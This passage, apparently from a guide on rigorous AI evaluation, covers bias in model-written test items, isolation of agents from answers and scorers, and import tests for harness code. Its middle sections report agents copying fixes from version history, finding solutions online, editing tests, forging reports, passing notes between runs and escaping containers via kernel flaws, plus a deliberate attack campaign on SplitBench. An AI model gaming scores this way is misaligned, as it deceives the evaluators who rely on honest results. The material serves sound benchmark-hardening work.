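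The evaluator should also search for failures in each model with the same budget and combine the results. In the earlier example, the combined set contains the 55 questions that A, B or both got wrong. Each model solves 15 of them, so the comparison between the two is fair again. But a third model, C, that also solves 60 of the original 100 has an advantage if nobody searched for its failures. Only 45 of the original questions are outside this set, so C solves at least 15 of the 55, and probably more.

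Using several generators reduces self-bias in a similar way, because each model writes only a small part of the test. When Yuan and colleagues combined mathematics questions from different generators, average self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Their full method, which also rewrites questions, checks labels and gives less biased generators more weight, uses about 30% more tokens.

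If a model that wrote test items is also being tested, its results on those items should appear separately. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of how models imitate assigned personalities, discloses that GPT-5.5 wrote 94 of its items and was one of the eight models tested. It reports GPT-5.5's results on those items. The main finding uses a separate set of 16 items, and the paper reaches the same conclusion when it recalculates that finding without GPT-5.5.

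Mixing generators can't remove a fault they all share. According to *SHELF* (2026), Gill and colleagues had models write new versions of two reading tests. The new questions met the original guidelines but were easier for models than the human-written ones. A test set drawn from several generators could therefore rank models correctly and still overstate how well they all read.

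## Keeping answers and scoring away from models that run code

An evaluator can read a text payload before the model sees it. An agent's payload also includes a working environment, usually a container, which is an isolated set of files and programs that shares its host computer's operating-system kernel. The design rule still applies, so every model should start from the same environment, and that environment should not contain the answer. But an agent can search the environment in seconds, and nobody can read all of it in advance because it may hold thousands of files and have an internet connection.

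Scoring is also harder than for multiple-choice questions, where the scorer can compare the model's answer with the answer key without running any code. To find out whether an agent fixed a bug, the harness usually has to run the agent's code. That code can read and change files and print anything, so the agent can still influence the score after it has stopped working.

### Answers in files and version history

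Benchmarks built from real software can easily include their own solutions. A SWE-bench task starts from a copy of a project as it was before its developers fixed a bug. If the copy's version history continues past that date, the agent can look up the real fix. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks unaided.

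Access to the answers doesn't always change the score. When CAISI searched its logs, it found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later versions of some projects, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. Deleting the later versions from the agent's copy of the project removes this access.

A model with an internet connection can find answers online even when they are kept out of its environment. CAISI let agents go online to install the software that SWE-bench tasks need, and on two of 498 tasks o3 used the connection to read a newer version of the library with the bug already fixed. On Cybench, whose challenges come from past hacking competitions, GPT-5 solved three challenges with solutions it found online and o3 solved one. According to NIST, when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the performance of models that had been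 looking up answers fell by about 15%. Installing the necessary software in advance removes the main reason for giving agents a connection.

### Tests, reports and leftover state

If the tests run where the agent worked, the agent may be able to change them. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive in the agent's environment. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) concludes that an agent could have scored 100% without doing any of the jobs.

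SWE-bench restores its test files before scoring, which undoes a model's edits to them. CAISI found eight cases in which o4-mini had edited test files, and the edits never helped. But the harness restores only the files on its list. Wang and colleagues point out that new files stay in place and that the test program loads certain configuration files automatically. A new configuration file can therefore change the reported results even though every test is intact. Copying only permitted kinds of file into a clean environment prevents this.

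The agent may also be able to write its own result. In FrontierSWE, another programming benchmark, the scorer saved its result in a folder that the agent could already write to. If the scorer stopped early, the harness could read a result that the agent had left there. The scorer should write to a place the agent never had access to, and the harness should count a missing result as a failure.

State can also carry over from one test case to the next. Houlamy and colleagues found an example in Terminal-Bench, where one task asks for a program that works in both Python and C. The harness tested the Python version and then the C version in the same environment, so the Python code could replace the compiled C program before the harness tested it. Giving each test a fresh environment prevents this.

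Runs in separate environments can still communicate through a shared service. Houlamy and colleagues recount an incident at OpenAI in which agents passed notes between runs using a shared login on a package mirror, a server that supplies software for installation. The evaluators had intended the agents to have access to that server. Each run needs its own login without permission to store anything there. The mirror also has to resist attack, because agents later used vulnerabilities in it to get past the network controls.

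### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues sorted reported cases into eight classes of flaws. They then built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark for these flaws and to test whether a high score is possible without doing the tasks.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and scorer share an environment or process | Score outside the agent's environment |
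| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Store the answer key elsewhere |
| Code execution in the evaluator | The scorer runs the agent's text as code | Read replies only as data |
| Unprotected AI judge | The judge follows instructions in the agent's answer | Mark the answer as data and check scores with fixed rules |
| Weak string matching | Any answer containing the right text passes | Require a near-exact match for short answers |
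| Gaps in scoring logic | An error or a skipped check counts as success | Check that an agent that does nothing scores zero |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer accepts a report that the agent's code could have changed | Judge the raw output instead |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | Grant only what each task requires |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On six of the ten, the main cause was a shared environment, a report the agent's code could modify, or both. These figures describe what a determined attacker could do. In its ordinary logs, CAISI found rates of successful cheating that were all below 5%.

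The researchers also had a coding agent patch the flaws, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but they cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. With up to three rounds of patching, that share fell below 10% on those four. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first round. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' basic design, because patching the code can't separate an agent from a scorer that still runs in the same environment.

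### What repairs do to scores

CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications, shows how much a repair can change a score. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by the benchmark's developers Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two main fixes.

In one type of task, the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server, and the scorer checked only whether the server had received a request. The developers became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this work, kept passing one of the more complex tasks. The agent had contacted the server directly over a network that the containers shared. The server now accepts requests only from the web application. The change affected three tasks, and success rates fell by up to 10%.

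Another type of task required the agent to extract data from a database by timing the database's responses. The scorer looked for a delay command in the database log, but a command can appear in the log without running. The agent now has to produce data from a particular column. This affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. The percentages presumably aren't percentage points on the full benchmark, since nine tasks are only 22.5% of its 40.

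The larger drop came from a weak check, which better isolation would not have fixed. The repairs also made scores hard to compare across versions. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a 90% result for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0, which doesn't show how the model would do on the repaired versions. The paper adds that version 2.1 changed one of the success criteria again.

### Protecting the scorer and protecting the data

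Blocking one way of cheating doesn't block the others. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this with three tasks in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning program. The workspace contained both the scoring script and the test data, so an agent could raise its score dishonestly by changing the script or letting its program train on the test data.

The researchers ran scripted attacks that always tried both. They tested four levels of protection with two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, and ran each combination 120 times. The results were the same for both models.

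| Protection | Changing the score worked | Using the test data worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring with a clean outside copy of the script | 0% | 100% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The scripts show which channels were open but not how often a model would use them. Agents with ordinary instructions to improve the metric tried to change the scoring in half of the runs and never touched the test data. That rate may not generalize, because Atinafu and Cohen gave two kinds of agent equal numbers of runs, and one kind might have tried to change the scoring every time and the other never.

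Scoring with a clean copy increased the ordinary agents' median run time by 25% to 31%. When an agent made no changes, full protection added only about 2%.

### Where the scoring happens

The simplest arrangement is to score in the agent's own container, as Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Lancer do. Everything the agent set up remains, including any server it started, so the harness can test almost any kind of work. But any tools the agent altered and processes it left running remain too.

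SWE-bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, instead copy the agent's changes into a fresh container and run the tests there. Any system tools the agent altered stay in the old container, but the agent's code still runs alongside the tests and can interfere with how their results are reported. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues ran the scorer in a clean container and repeatedly strengthened it. The strongest attacker, which could read the scoring code, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

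The third arrangement is to compare outputs with the answer key outside any container that runs the agent's code.

| Place of scoring | Altered tools | Forged test reports | Answers within reach of the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's container | Can affect the score | Can affect the score | Usually, once the tests are there |
| Fresh container | Mostly left behind | Can affect the score | Usually, while the tests run |
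| Outside both | Left behind | No effect if the scorer compares values | No |

Comparing outputs outside the container is easy when the agent's work is a list of predictions. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build prediction models for 36 tasks from scientific papers. The agent received training data and unlabelled test data, and wrote a file of predictions. A program outside the container then compared the file with the correct labels, which were never in the container. The container's only outside connection was a relay to the AI provider, which blocked web search requests. An audit of these runs and some related experiments found eight attempts in which the agent asked for a withheld file, and each time the file was absent.

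Even this arrangement can't protect an answer that is in the inputs. Ellington and colleagues dropped a task from one of their comparisons because the number of times each row appeared in the test file revealed its label.

### How SplitBench scores code

SplitBench, the framework by Houlamy and colleagues, extends the third arrangement to tasks where the harness has to run the agent's code. Their main example is a DeepSWE task that involves ABS, a small programming language. The agent has to extend the language's interpreter (the program that runs ABS code) so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second character, returns "ace". The evaluation has seven steps:

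1. The agent edits the interpreter's source code in its own environment. It can try out expressions there, but these trials don't count towards the score.
2. After the agent stops, SplitBench collects the files it changed, leaving out test files and compiled programs.
3. SplitBench applies the changes to a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter.
4. A trusted component called the Oracle, which holds the answer key, releases a list of expressions to an evaluation environment with no network connection. The list contains `"abcdef"[::2]` but not "ace".
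5. In that environment, a small program called the adapter runs each expression through the agent's interpreter and returns the results without judging them.
6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the required structure and is not too large.
7. The Oracle compares the result with "ace" and decides whether the agent passes.

In the original benchmark, one test file contained the expression, the expected value and the comparison, and it ran next to the agent's code. SplitBench sends only the expression to the environment that runs the agent's code. The converted task has 109 inputs in four groups, and each group gets a fresh environment.

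Houlamy and colleagues assume that the agent's code may take over the whole evaluation environment, including the adapter, and could then return any output. Returning a message that all tests have passed wouldn't work, because the Oracle checks the returned values. The code would have to return the correct value, such as "ace", for an expression it receives only at that moment, and the usual way to do that is to implement the feature. Crashing the environment doesn't help either, since the Oracle counts a crash or a timeout as a failure.

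Some tasks don't require the agent's code to run. In Terminal-Bench's chess task, for example, the agent writes the best moves to a file, and the Oracle compares the file with the expected moves.

The scoring code can be public, because only the hidden data and a random seed have to stay secret. SplitBench also restricts what the Oracle's code may import, mainly to catch mistakes by the person who wrote that code.

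### Whether converted tasks give the same scores

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE version 1.1, and succeeded with 180. For each task, one AI agent wrote the conversion and another reviewed it, at a median cost of about $10. The reviewers asked for changes to 173 of the 180 first drafts and found security problems in 67. Each conversion also had to pass a set of admission tests.

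To check that the conversions had not changed the tasks, the researchers had two agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one on GPT 6.1 Sol, attempt them with both scoring systems. The researchers then ran the original scorer and SplitBench on the same files, and the results matched in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%).

In five of the 18 disagreements, the original scorer wrongly counted crashed tests as passes. In 12 others, the agent had changed or added test files. The original scorer ran those files, while SplitBench used the official ones. The last disagreement involved a program whose result depended on timing.

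The 98.7% figure excludes seven sets of files that couldn't be compared because two conversions wrongly rejected them for containing symbolic links (files that point to other files). Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the figure only to 98.2%. The figure also excludes five tasks whose tests check things that a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server.

The agents passed about as many tasks under SplitBench as before. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in two runs with the original scoring, and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. GPT passed 142 in both original runs, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench. Part of GPT's decline may be due to SplitBench's stricter network rules, but it could also be due to chance, because the agents attempted every task again.

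### Attacks on the converted tasks

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the converted tasks without solving them. It made one attempt at each task with only a general description of SplitBench, and one with all the scoring code but not the answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The others ended as follows:

| Outcome | General description | All scoring code |
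|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because of weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with publicly available answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Of the 64 passes, 47 were due to weak tests in the original benchmarks. When Houlamy and colleagues ran those 47 solutions through the original scorers, 40 passed too.

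One of the conversion errors was in the chess task. The expected answer should have been only in the Oracle's hidden data, but a comment in the Oracle's code also stated it, and the attacker found it there. An automated search of the code for values from the answer key would probably have caught this. The other faulty conversion did not check a server that the agent was supposed to set up. Both conversions had passed the AI review. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review each conversion unless the benchmark's developers run a similar attack campaign.

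The faked implementations reveal a limit of the design, since the Oracle cannot detect how a program computed its values. In one, the agent had to add statistical functions to a software library but passed the requests on to another library that already had them. The values were correct, but someone reading the submitted code could easily see where they came from.

The attacker found no flaws in 307 completed attempts, which is good evidence but is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%. The researchers had also told it not to try to escape from its container or attack the relay. SplitBench assumes that containers hold, but they sometimes fail. In the OpenAI incident, agents used a known vulnerability in the Linux kernel to act outside their container. Running each environment in its own virtual machine would make such an escape harder, but it would not stop a forged test report.

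Of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, 87 still accept the original test runner's reported results for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Many tasks include these tests, sometimes thousands of them, and converting them by hand would have taken a lot of work. An agent could forge the reported results and pass despite breaking existing features, though it would still need the right values for the new feature.

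### The costs of isolation

Of the 22 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues could not convert, 14 don't fit the design. Some of these require special system privileges or a server that keeps running after the agent stops. Four set a speed target, which SplitBench can't check because the agent's code controls the environment where speed would be measured. A benchmark like KernelBench, where speed is part of the score, would therefore need another kind of protection.

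Dropping tasks also changes the benchmark. Only 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks were converted, so a score on them isn't comparable with published scores on all 89. An evaluator could score the other 21 tasks the old way and report them separately, so that readers can see which results have weaker protection.

Restricting the network makes the test less realistic. Programmers look things up online, and an agent that does this well is more useful. SplitBench lets each task list the websites its agent may visit, and turns off the AI provider's web search by default. But a list of permitted sites can't control what the agent does on them. If a task requires a site that also hosts the solution, the evaluator has to either risk a leak or test under artificial conditions. For comparing models, artificial conditions are usually the lesser problem, because they are the same for every model, whereas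 only some models will find the leak.

SplitBench added little running time in this case. Sonnet's median attempt took 157 seconds with it and 152 without, and GPT's took 280 with it and 279 without.

Reviewing logs after the run is an alternative to isolation that takes less work and requires no changes to the benchmark. But reviewers can miss cases, and the agent could mislead them because it writes much of the log. Log review is still worth doing alongside isolation because it can reveal a faked implementation.

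Neither approach makes a weak test stronger. The 47 passes through weak tests involved 34 tasks, with 29 in Terminal-Bench (43% of its converted tasks) and five in DeepSWE (4%), so test quality varies a great deal between benchmarks. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checked only whether the correct number appeared somewhere in the file, so it accepted a file containing every number below ten million. Requiring the file to contain a single number would fix this.

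A weak test can pass an agent that does nothing. Some requests in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that includes the airline tasks mentioned earlier, are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to leave the database unchanged. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, these make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that takes no action would score 38%. The scorer could also require the agent to tell the customer that the request is impossible. But any such change creates a new version of the benchmark, and evaluators have to retest older models before comparing them with new ones.

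## Tests that check what the payload code imports

A later code change can undo the repair to a harness. If a developer moves the text-trimming helper from the earlier example back into a module that imports the model registry, the payload code loads PyTorch again, but the scores still look plausible. An import test fails when that happens. It is usually the easiest isolation test to write, because Python keeps a table of every module a process has loaded.

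### A test in a fresh interpreter

The test starts a new Python interpreter, imports the payload module and builds one payload. It then goes through the table of loaded modules and fails if it finds a model library or the harness's own package of model classes. For an imaginary harness with a `payloads` module and a `models` package, it could look like this:

```python
import subprocess, sys

CHECK = """
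import sys
from harness.payloads import build_payload
assert build_payload("photosynthesis", item=0)
banned = ("torch", "transformers", "harness.models")
found = [m for m in tuple(sys.modules)
         if any((m + ".").startswith(b + ".") for b in banned)]
sys.exit(f"payload code loaded {found}" if found else 0)
"""

def test_payload_code_loads_no_model():
    run = subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-I", "-c", CHECK],
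                         capture_output=True, text=True)
    assert run.returncode == 0, run.stderr
```

`CHECK` runs in the new interpreter. Calling `sys.exit` with a message prints the message and makes the process report a failure. An error while building the payload also fails the test, so a broken payload module can't pass by loading nothing. The added dots make `torch` match `torch.nn` but not `torchvision`, which is a separate library. The `-I` option makes Python ignore `PYTHON*` environment variables and the current folder, so a setting or stray file on one developer's machine is less likely to change the result. Because Python won't look for the harness in the current folder, the developer has to install it as a package.

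The test needs its own process because an earlier test in a shared one may have loaded PyTorch to try out a model class. The check would then fail even if the payload code never imports PyTorch. Comparing the table before and after the payload import would avoid that false alarm, but it would also miss payload code that does import PyTorch, because importing a library already in the table adds no entry.

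A test suite may load model code early on purpose. In vLLM-Omni, a companion project to the model server vLLM, test files loaded the same vLLM modules in different orders, so some registration code could run twice and stop the tests with a duplicate-name error. To prevent this, a test helper now loads those modules before anything else. An import test in the same process could then no longer show which modules the payload code had loaded itself.

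The test also has to build a payload, because some imports run only when a function is called. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to change how Python handles imports, estimates that developers have placed about 17% of the imports in Python's standard library, excluding its tests, inside functions to delay them. A payload module might import the model's tokenizer only in the function that shortens few-shot examples. Importing the module doesn't run that function, so a test that only imports the module would pass without detecting the tokenizer import.

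Building one payload may not call that function either, for example if the item is short and needs no trimming. It is therefore better to build a payload for every kind of task, including one with few-shot examples and one that exceeds the length limit. The test can build them all in the same new process, since none of them should load a model library. If one does, the developer can rerun the tasks separately to find out which.

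The test can list the top-level packages that payload code may load, accept everything in the standard library, and fail on anything else. Unlike a list of banned names, this catches model libraries that nobody thought to ban, including new ones. This takes more maintenance, because every harmless new dependency fails the test until a developer adds it to the list.

The test should cover only the code that produces the neutral messages. The wrapper that adds a model's chat format may need that model's tokenizer, and importing it would make the test fail every time.

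### Reading the import graph

A tool can also find forbidden imports without running any code. It reads the source files, notes every import statement, and builds a graph with an arrow from each module to the modules it imports. import-linter, an open-source tool for Python, compares such a graph with rules that it calls contracts. A forbidden contract for the imaginary harness looks like this:

```ini
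[importlinter]
root_package = harness
include_external_packages = True

[importlinter:contract:payloads]
name = Payload code must not import models
type = forbidden
source_modules =
    harness.payloads
forbidden_modules =
    harness.models
    torch
    transformers
```

The contract also covers indirect imports. In the text-helper example, the tool reports the whole chain of imports from `payloads` to PyTorch. A listing of loaded modules shows that PyTorch is loaded, but the developer may have to search for the import that brought it in.

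A layers contract instead orders modules so that a higher layer may import a lower one, but not the reverse. With the runner at the top, the model classes below it and the payload code at the bottom, payload code can't import either of the others. This suits a harness with many parts, because one contract covers every pair of layers. This order still lets model classes import payload code. To forbid imports in both directions, a developer can put model classes and payload code in the same layer and mark them as independent.

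Reading the source is fast and covers every function, including those that no test runs. But the tool treats an outside package as a single node and doesn't follow the imports within it. If the payload code uses a dataset library that loads PyTorch, the graph links the payload code to the dataset library but doesn't link the library to PyTorch.

The tool can also misread imports in the harness's own code. Debian's *_lazy_import.py*, a copy of a PyTorch source file, contains examples of two such errors. Its ordinary import statements for `onnx` and `onnxscript`, two packages for exchanging models between programs, are in a block meant only for type checkers. Type checkers check a program's data types without running it, so these statements have no effect when the program runs. At run time, the file creates stand-in objects that hold only the packages' names. When other code first uses one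 of these objects, the object passes its package's name to `importlib.import_module`, which loads the module named in a text string.

A graph that counts the type-checking block thus includes an import that doesn't happen there. import-linter has a setting to leave out such blocks, which removes the false alarm, but the graph then misses an import that may happen later. The setting doesn't help with the text string.

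### Blocking the import

A test can make any attempt to load PyTorch fail, instead of checking afterwards whether it was loaded. The shortest way is to set `sys.modules["torch"] = None` in a new process before importing the payload code. Python then raises an import error at the line that imports PyTorch, and the traceback shows every call that led there.

Many programs treat import errors as normal, though. Code with an optional feature often tries to import a library and carries on without it if the import fails. The payload code would then pass the test, but on an evaluator's machine with PyTorch installed it would load the library after all. A different kind of error is harder to miss:

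```python
class Block:
    def find_spec(self, name, path=None, target=None):
        if name.split(".")[0] in {"torch", "transformers"}:
            raise RuntimeError(f"payload code tried to import {name}")

sys.meta_path.insert(0, Block())
```

`sys.meta_path` is the list of objects that Python consults, in order, to find a module that isn't loaded yet. The new object comes first in that list and stops any search for a banned name. Code that catches only import errors no longer hides the attempt, but code that catches every error still does. This version also adds a false alarm, because some libraries search for PyTorch only to check whether it is available, without loading it, and that search now fails too.

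Python's audit hooks, functions that run when certain events occur, can also abort an operation. According to Python's *sys* reference page, malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks that a Python program adds. Any code in the process can also remove the class above from the list, so both methods are suited to finding accidental imports rather than stopping malicious code.

### Running without the library

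The most direct check is to run the payload code in an environment without the model library. Harnesses with optional model backends, like lm-evaluation-harness, are well suited to this. An automated job installs the base package in an empty environment and builds a set of payloads, and it fails if the payload code needs PyTorch.

Running the test in an environment without the library also works when the payload code starts a second program, because a child process that uses the same installation can't load the library either. A module listing covers only one process, so it doesn't include what a child process loads, and a class that blocks imports exists only in the memory of the process that created it.

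The job has to build payloads here too, because an import can succeed even when a package is missing. vLLM's *import utils* contains a placeholder for optional packages that a user hasn't installed. The program can import the placeholder normally, and it raises an error, with advice on what to install, only when code tries to use the package. A harness with similar placeholders would start normally in the minimal environment and fail only at the first payload that needs the missing package.

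Optional imports are a bigger weakness. Suppose the payload code shortens examples using the model's tokenizer if `transformers` is available and by word count otherwise. It would use word counts and pass in the minimal environment, but use the tokenizer on the machine that produces the published scores. Listing the loaded modules in the full environment would reveal the import.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
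|---|---|---|
| Listing loaded modules | Every import during the test, including those inside other packages | Functions the test doesn't run, child processes |
| Reading the import graph | Import statements anywhere in the harness's own code | Names passed as text, imports inside other packages |
| Blocking the import | Each attempt, with the line that made it | Functions the test doesn't run, child processes, attempts whose errors the code hides |
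| Running without the library | Code that can't work without the library, including child processes | Optional imports, functions the test doesn't run |

The listing is the best test to start with, because it checks the installation that evaluators use and needs no extra tools. An import graph is a good second check, since it covers functions the listing never reaches. A minimal environment takes longer to set up, and testing in one before each release is probably enough.

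### Import tests in real projects

The closest published match to the test above is PyTorch's `test/onnx/test_lazy_import.py`, which checks that importing `torch.onnx`, the part of PyTorch that exports models, doesn't also load certain optional packages. It starts a new Python interpreter in an empty temporary folder, so no local file can shadow a package. It runs the interpreter with `-X importtime`, which makes Python print each module's name and loading time. The test fails if a forbidden name appears in the output.

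Indentation in that output shows which module loaded which. The test prints the full output on failure, so a developer can trace the chain of imports. But the test imports `torch.onnx` without exporting a model, so it can't find imports that happen during an export. It also searches for a space followed by the package's name, which prevents a match in the middle of a longer name but not at the start of one. A search for `onnx` would also find `onnxscript`.

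PyTorch delays these imports to save start-up time, not to protect a measurement. *Delving into what happens when you `import torch`*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, lists `torch.onnx` among several parts the developers stopped loading at start-up and measures the effect on loading time.

vLLM has a test file called `test_lazy_outlines.py`. Its name suggests that it checks when vLLM loads Outlines, a library that forces a model's output into a given format. In a log on Buildkite, a service that runs automated tests, the command for vLLM's tests of its `LLM` interface runs a whole folder but leaves this file out. A likely reason is that other tests in the folder load Outlines first.

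The software that lets PyTorch run on Huawei's Ascend chips has a test file, `test/test_torch_npu_init.py`, with one list of modules that should be loaded and another of modules that should not. According to an automated code review on GitCode, a change moved one module from the first list to the second because the software now loads it only when needed.

A harness could also use both a list of banned modules and a list of required ones. If the payload code fails to load its task definitions, its module table might be almost empty, which would pass a test that only bans names. Requiring a few modules to be present catches this failure.

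These examples all come from software that runs models, not from evaluation harnesses. They show that the test is practical in large projects, but not how often it would find a fault in payload code.

### A list of permitted imports in SplitBench

Houlamy and colleagues restrict imports in the code that holds the answers rather than in the payload code. Before any run, SplitBench checks the code of each task's Oracle and accepts only imports that compute something, such as `math`. This rule would be too strict for payload code, which usually needs at least a dataset library and a template language. An Oracle only has to prepare test inputs and compare values.

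The paper states that the check is meant to catch honest mistakes and doesn't confine a hostile Oracle. A list of permitted imports is a weak barrier in Python, because code can open a file with a built-in function that needs no import.

The import check also can't prevent every mistake. In one of the team's own conversions, the Oracle used a number reported by the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve. A huge number could have used up the host computer's memory, and the check would have missed this because reserving memory requires no import. SplitBench therefore also runs the Oracle in its own process, with limits on time and memory. If the Oracle crashes or exceeds a limit while judging a result, the agent fails that test case and the host keeps running.

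### What these tests miss

Payload code can use a model without importing anything, as lm-evaluation-harness does when it calls the model object's own template function. If another part of the program creates that object and supplies it to the payload code, an import test of the payload module passes even though the payload depends on the model. To detect this dependence, a test must compare the payloads produced for different models.

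Plug-ins are a problem for these tests because the set of imports depends on what else is installed. A Python package can declare in its installation data that it offers a new kind of task or model, for example, and a harness can load every package that does so. The Ascend software registers three back ends with PyTorch in this way. No file in PyTorch's own code has to name them, so a graph of PyTorch's imports wouldn't include them. A module listing includes only the plug-ins on the test machine, so an evaluator with an additional plug-in might load a model library that no developer's test found.

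The remedy is to check the run that produces the scores. The process that builds the payloads can write its list of loaded modules to a file beside them. This takes one line of code and leaves a record for each published score. The record includes modules loaded by plug-ins and any module that the program chose by name during the run.

The result of an import test can also change when the harness's own code hasn't. vLLM (2026) describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed on the Wednesday, although none of the code changes in between looked related. The build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU programs. The developers had similar trouble with other packages, including indirect dependencies, and now keep a lock file that fixes the exact version of every package. An update to a dataset library could likewise make it start loading PyTorch without notice. The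 import test should therefore run after every dependency update as well as every code change, and a lock file makes the dependency updates visible.

The import test raises a false alarm if a dataset library loads PyTorch whenever it is available, perhaps to offer conversions that the harness never uses. The harness's developers can't change the library's behavior, but they can exempt it after checking that it draws no random numbers and changes no settings the payload code relies on. The exemption also hides any later import of PyTorch by the payload code itself, so it works well to add an import-graph rule, which still forbids the harness's own code to import PyTorch. Alternatively, the developers can load the data in a separate process and pass on plain rows, which keeps the test strict but adds a process to maintain.

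### Lazy imports in Python 3.15

Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, makes module listings harder to interpret. According to Python's release notes, a developer can now write `lazy import torch` at the top of a file, and Python loads the library only when the program first uses the name. Galindo Salgado and colleagues say lazy imports cut start-up time by 50% to 70% for command-line tools, so harness developers have a good reason to use them.

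Until the library is first used, it is missing from `sys.modules`, the table that the import test reads. Its name appears in a separate set, `sys.lazy_modules`.

| Import | In `sys.modules` | In `sys.lazy_modules` |
|---|---|---|
| `import torch` | Yes | No |
| `lazy import torch`, not used yet | No | Yes |
| `lazy import torch`, after first use | Yes | No |

The listing is still a correct check of whether the model library has affected a payload, because a library that Python hasn't loaded has had no side effects. But the effects may now come later. If the payload code first uses the library on item 21, any random number that the library draws while loading changes the choices from item 21 onwards. A test that builds only the first payload would miss this.

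In the forum discussion of *PEP 810*, one participant suggests that a project's unit tests check `sys.modules` in a subprocess, as the test above does. Another replies that no tool could do this automatically, because whether an import is unwanted depends on what the developer intended. This is less of a problem for a harness, because its design rule already specifies which imports are unwanted.

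The test can also look for the banned names in `sys.lazy_modules`. It shouldn't require the set to be empty, because Python's own libraries have begun to use lazy imports. Schreiner and Smith describe one such change in *use lazy imports for concurrent.futures* and note that names from that module will now appear in the set.

Older lazy loaders behave differently. The usual recipe for `LazyLoader`, from Python's standard library, immediately puts a placeholder in `sys.modules`, so a library is listed there before its code has run. NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, has its own lazy loader and a test of that loader's effect on `sys.modules`.

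Lazy imports can also make the test pass when it should fail. Python 3.15 has a setting, `all`, that makes nearly every top-level import lazy, and users can turn it on with an environment variable. A test that only imports the payload file would then pass even if the file began with an ordinary `import torch`. The `-I` option in the example protects against this because it makes the new interpreter ignore the variable.

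To find out what could load, a developer can run the test a second time with all lazy imports turned off. *PEP 810* describes a setting called `none` for this purpose, and Python's pre-release documentation still included it. The release notes list only `all` and `normal`, and Schreiner and Smith write that lazy imports "cannot be disabled". The release does have a filter, a function that decides for each import whether it may be lazy. A filter that always refuses has the same effect:

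```python
sys.set_lazy_imports_filter(lambda importer, name, fromlist: False)
```

This line has to run before the payload import. It doesn't affect imports inside functions, which Python still runs only when the program calls the function. The second run may also fail for an unrelated reason. Two modules that import each other sometimes work only because one of the imports is lazy, and forcing both imports to run immediately stops the program before it builds a payload.

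Type annotations, which state what kind of data a function expects, can have the opposite effect. Developers used to put imports needed only for annotations in a block for type checkers, so that they never ran. Python 3.15 lets developers make these imports lazy instead, which *PEP 810* recommends as cleaner. But the library then loads if any code reads the annotations while the program runs. If a payload function's annotations mention a tokenizer class, a tool that generates documentation or checks inputs could load the whole model library just by inspecting the function.

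## Tests that check whether information crosses the boundary

An import test shows which code the payload process loaded, but not what data reached it. Payload code that loads no model library can still print an answer field, reuse a payload saved for another model, or drop worked examples to fit a length limit that another part of the harness supplied as a plain number. To find such faults, a developer has to run the harness, change something that shouldn't affect the output, and check that it doesn't.

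### Comparing payloads for two models

Under the design rule, the payload doesn't depend on the model under test. To check this, the developer configures the harness for one model, builds the payload for every item, and saves the neutral messages before the wrapper adds a chat format. The developer repeats this for a second model in a new process. A separate program then prints a fingerprint of each saved payload:

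```python
import hashlib, json, sys

for line in open(sys.argv[1], encoding="utf-8"):
    item = json.loads(line)
    text = json.dumps(item["messages"], sort_keys=True)
    print(item["id"], hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest())
```

The fingerprint is a hash, a 64-character code that changes if even one letter of the text changes. The test passes if every item has the same fingerprint for both models. Separate fingerprints take up more space than a single one for the whole file, but they show which item differs when the test fails. If the payload includes images or other files, the fingerprint has to cover their contents as well as their names.

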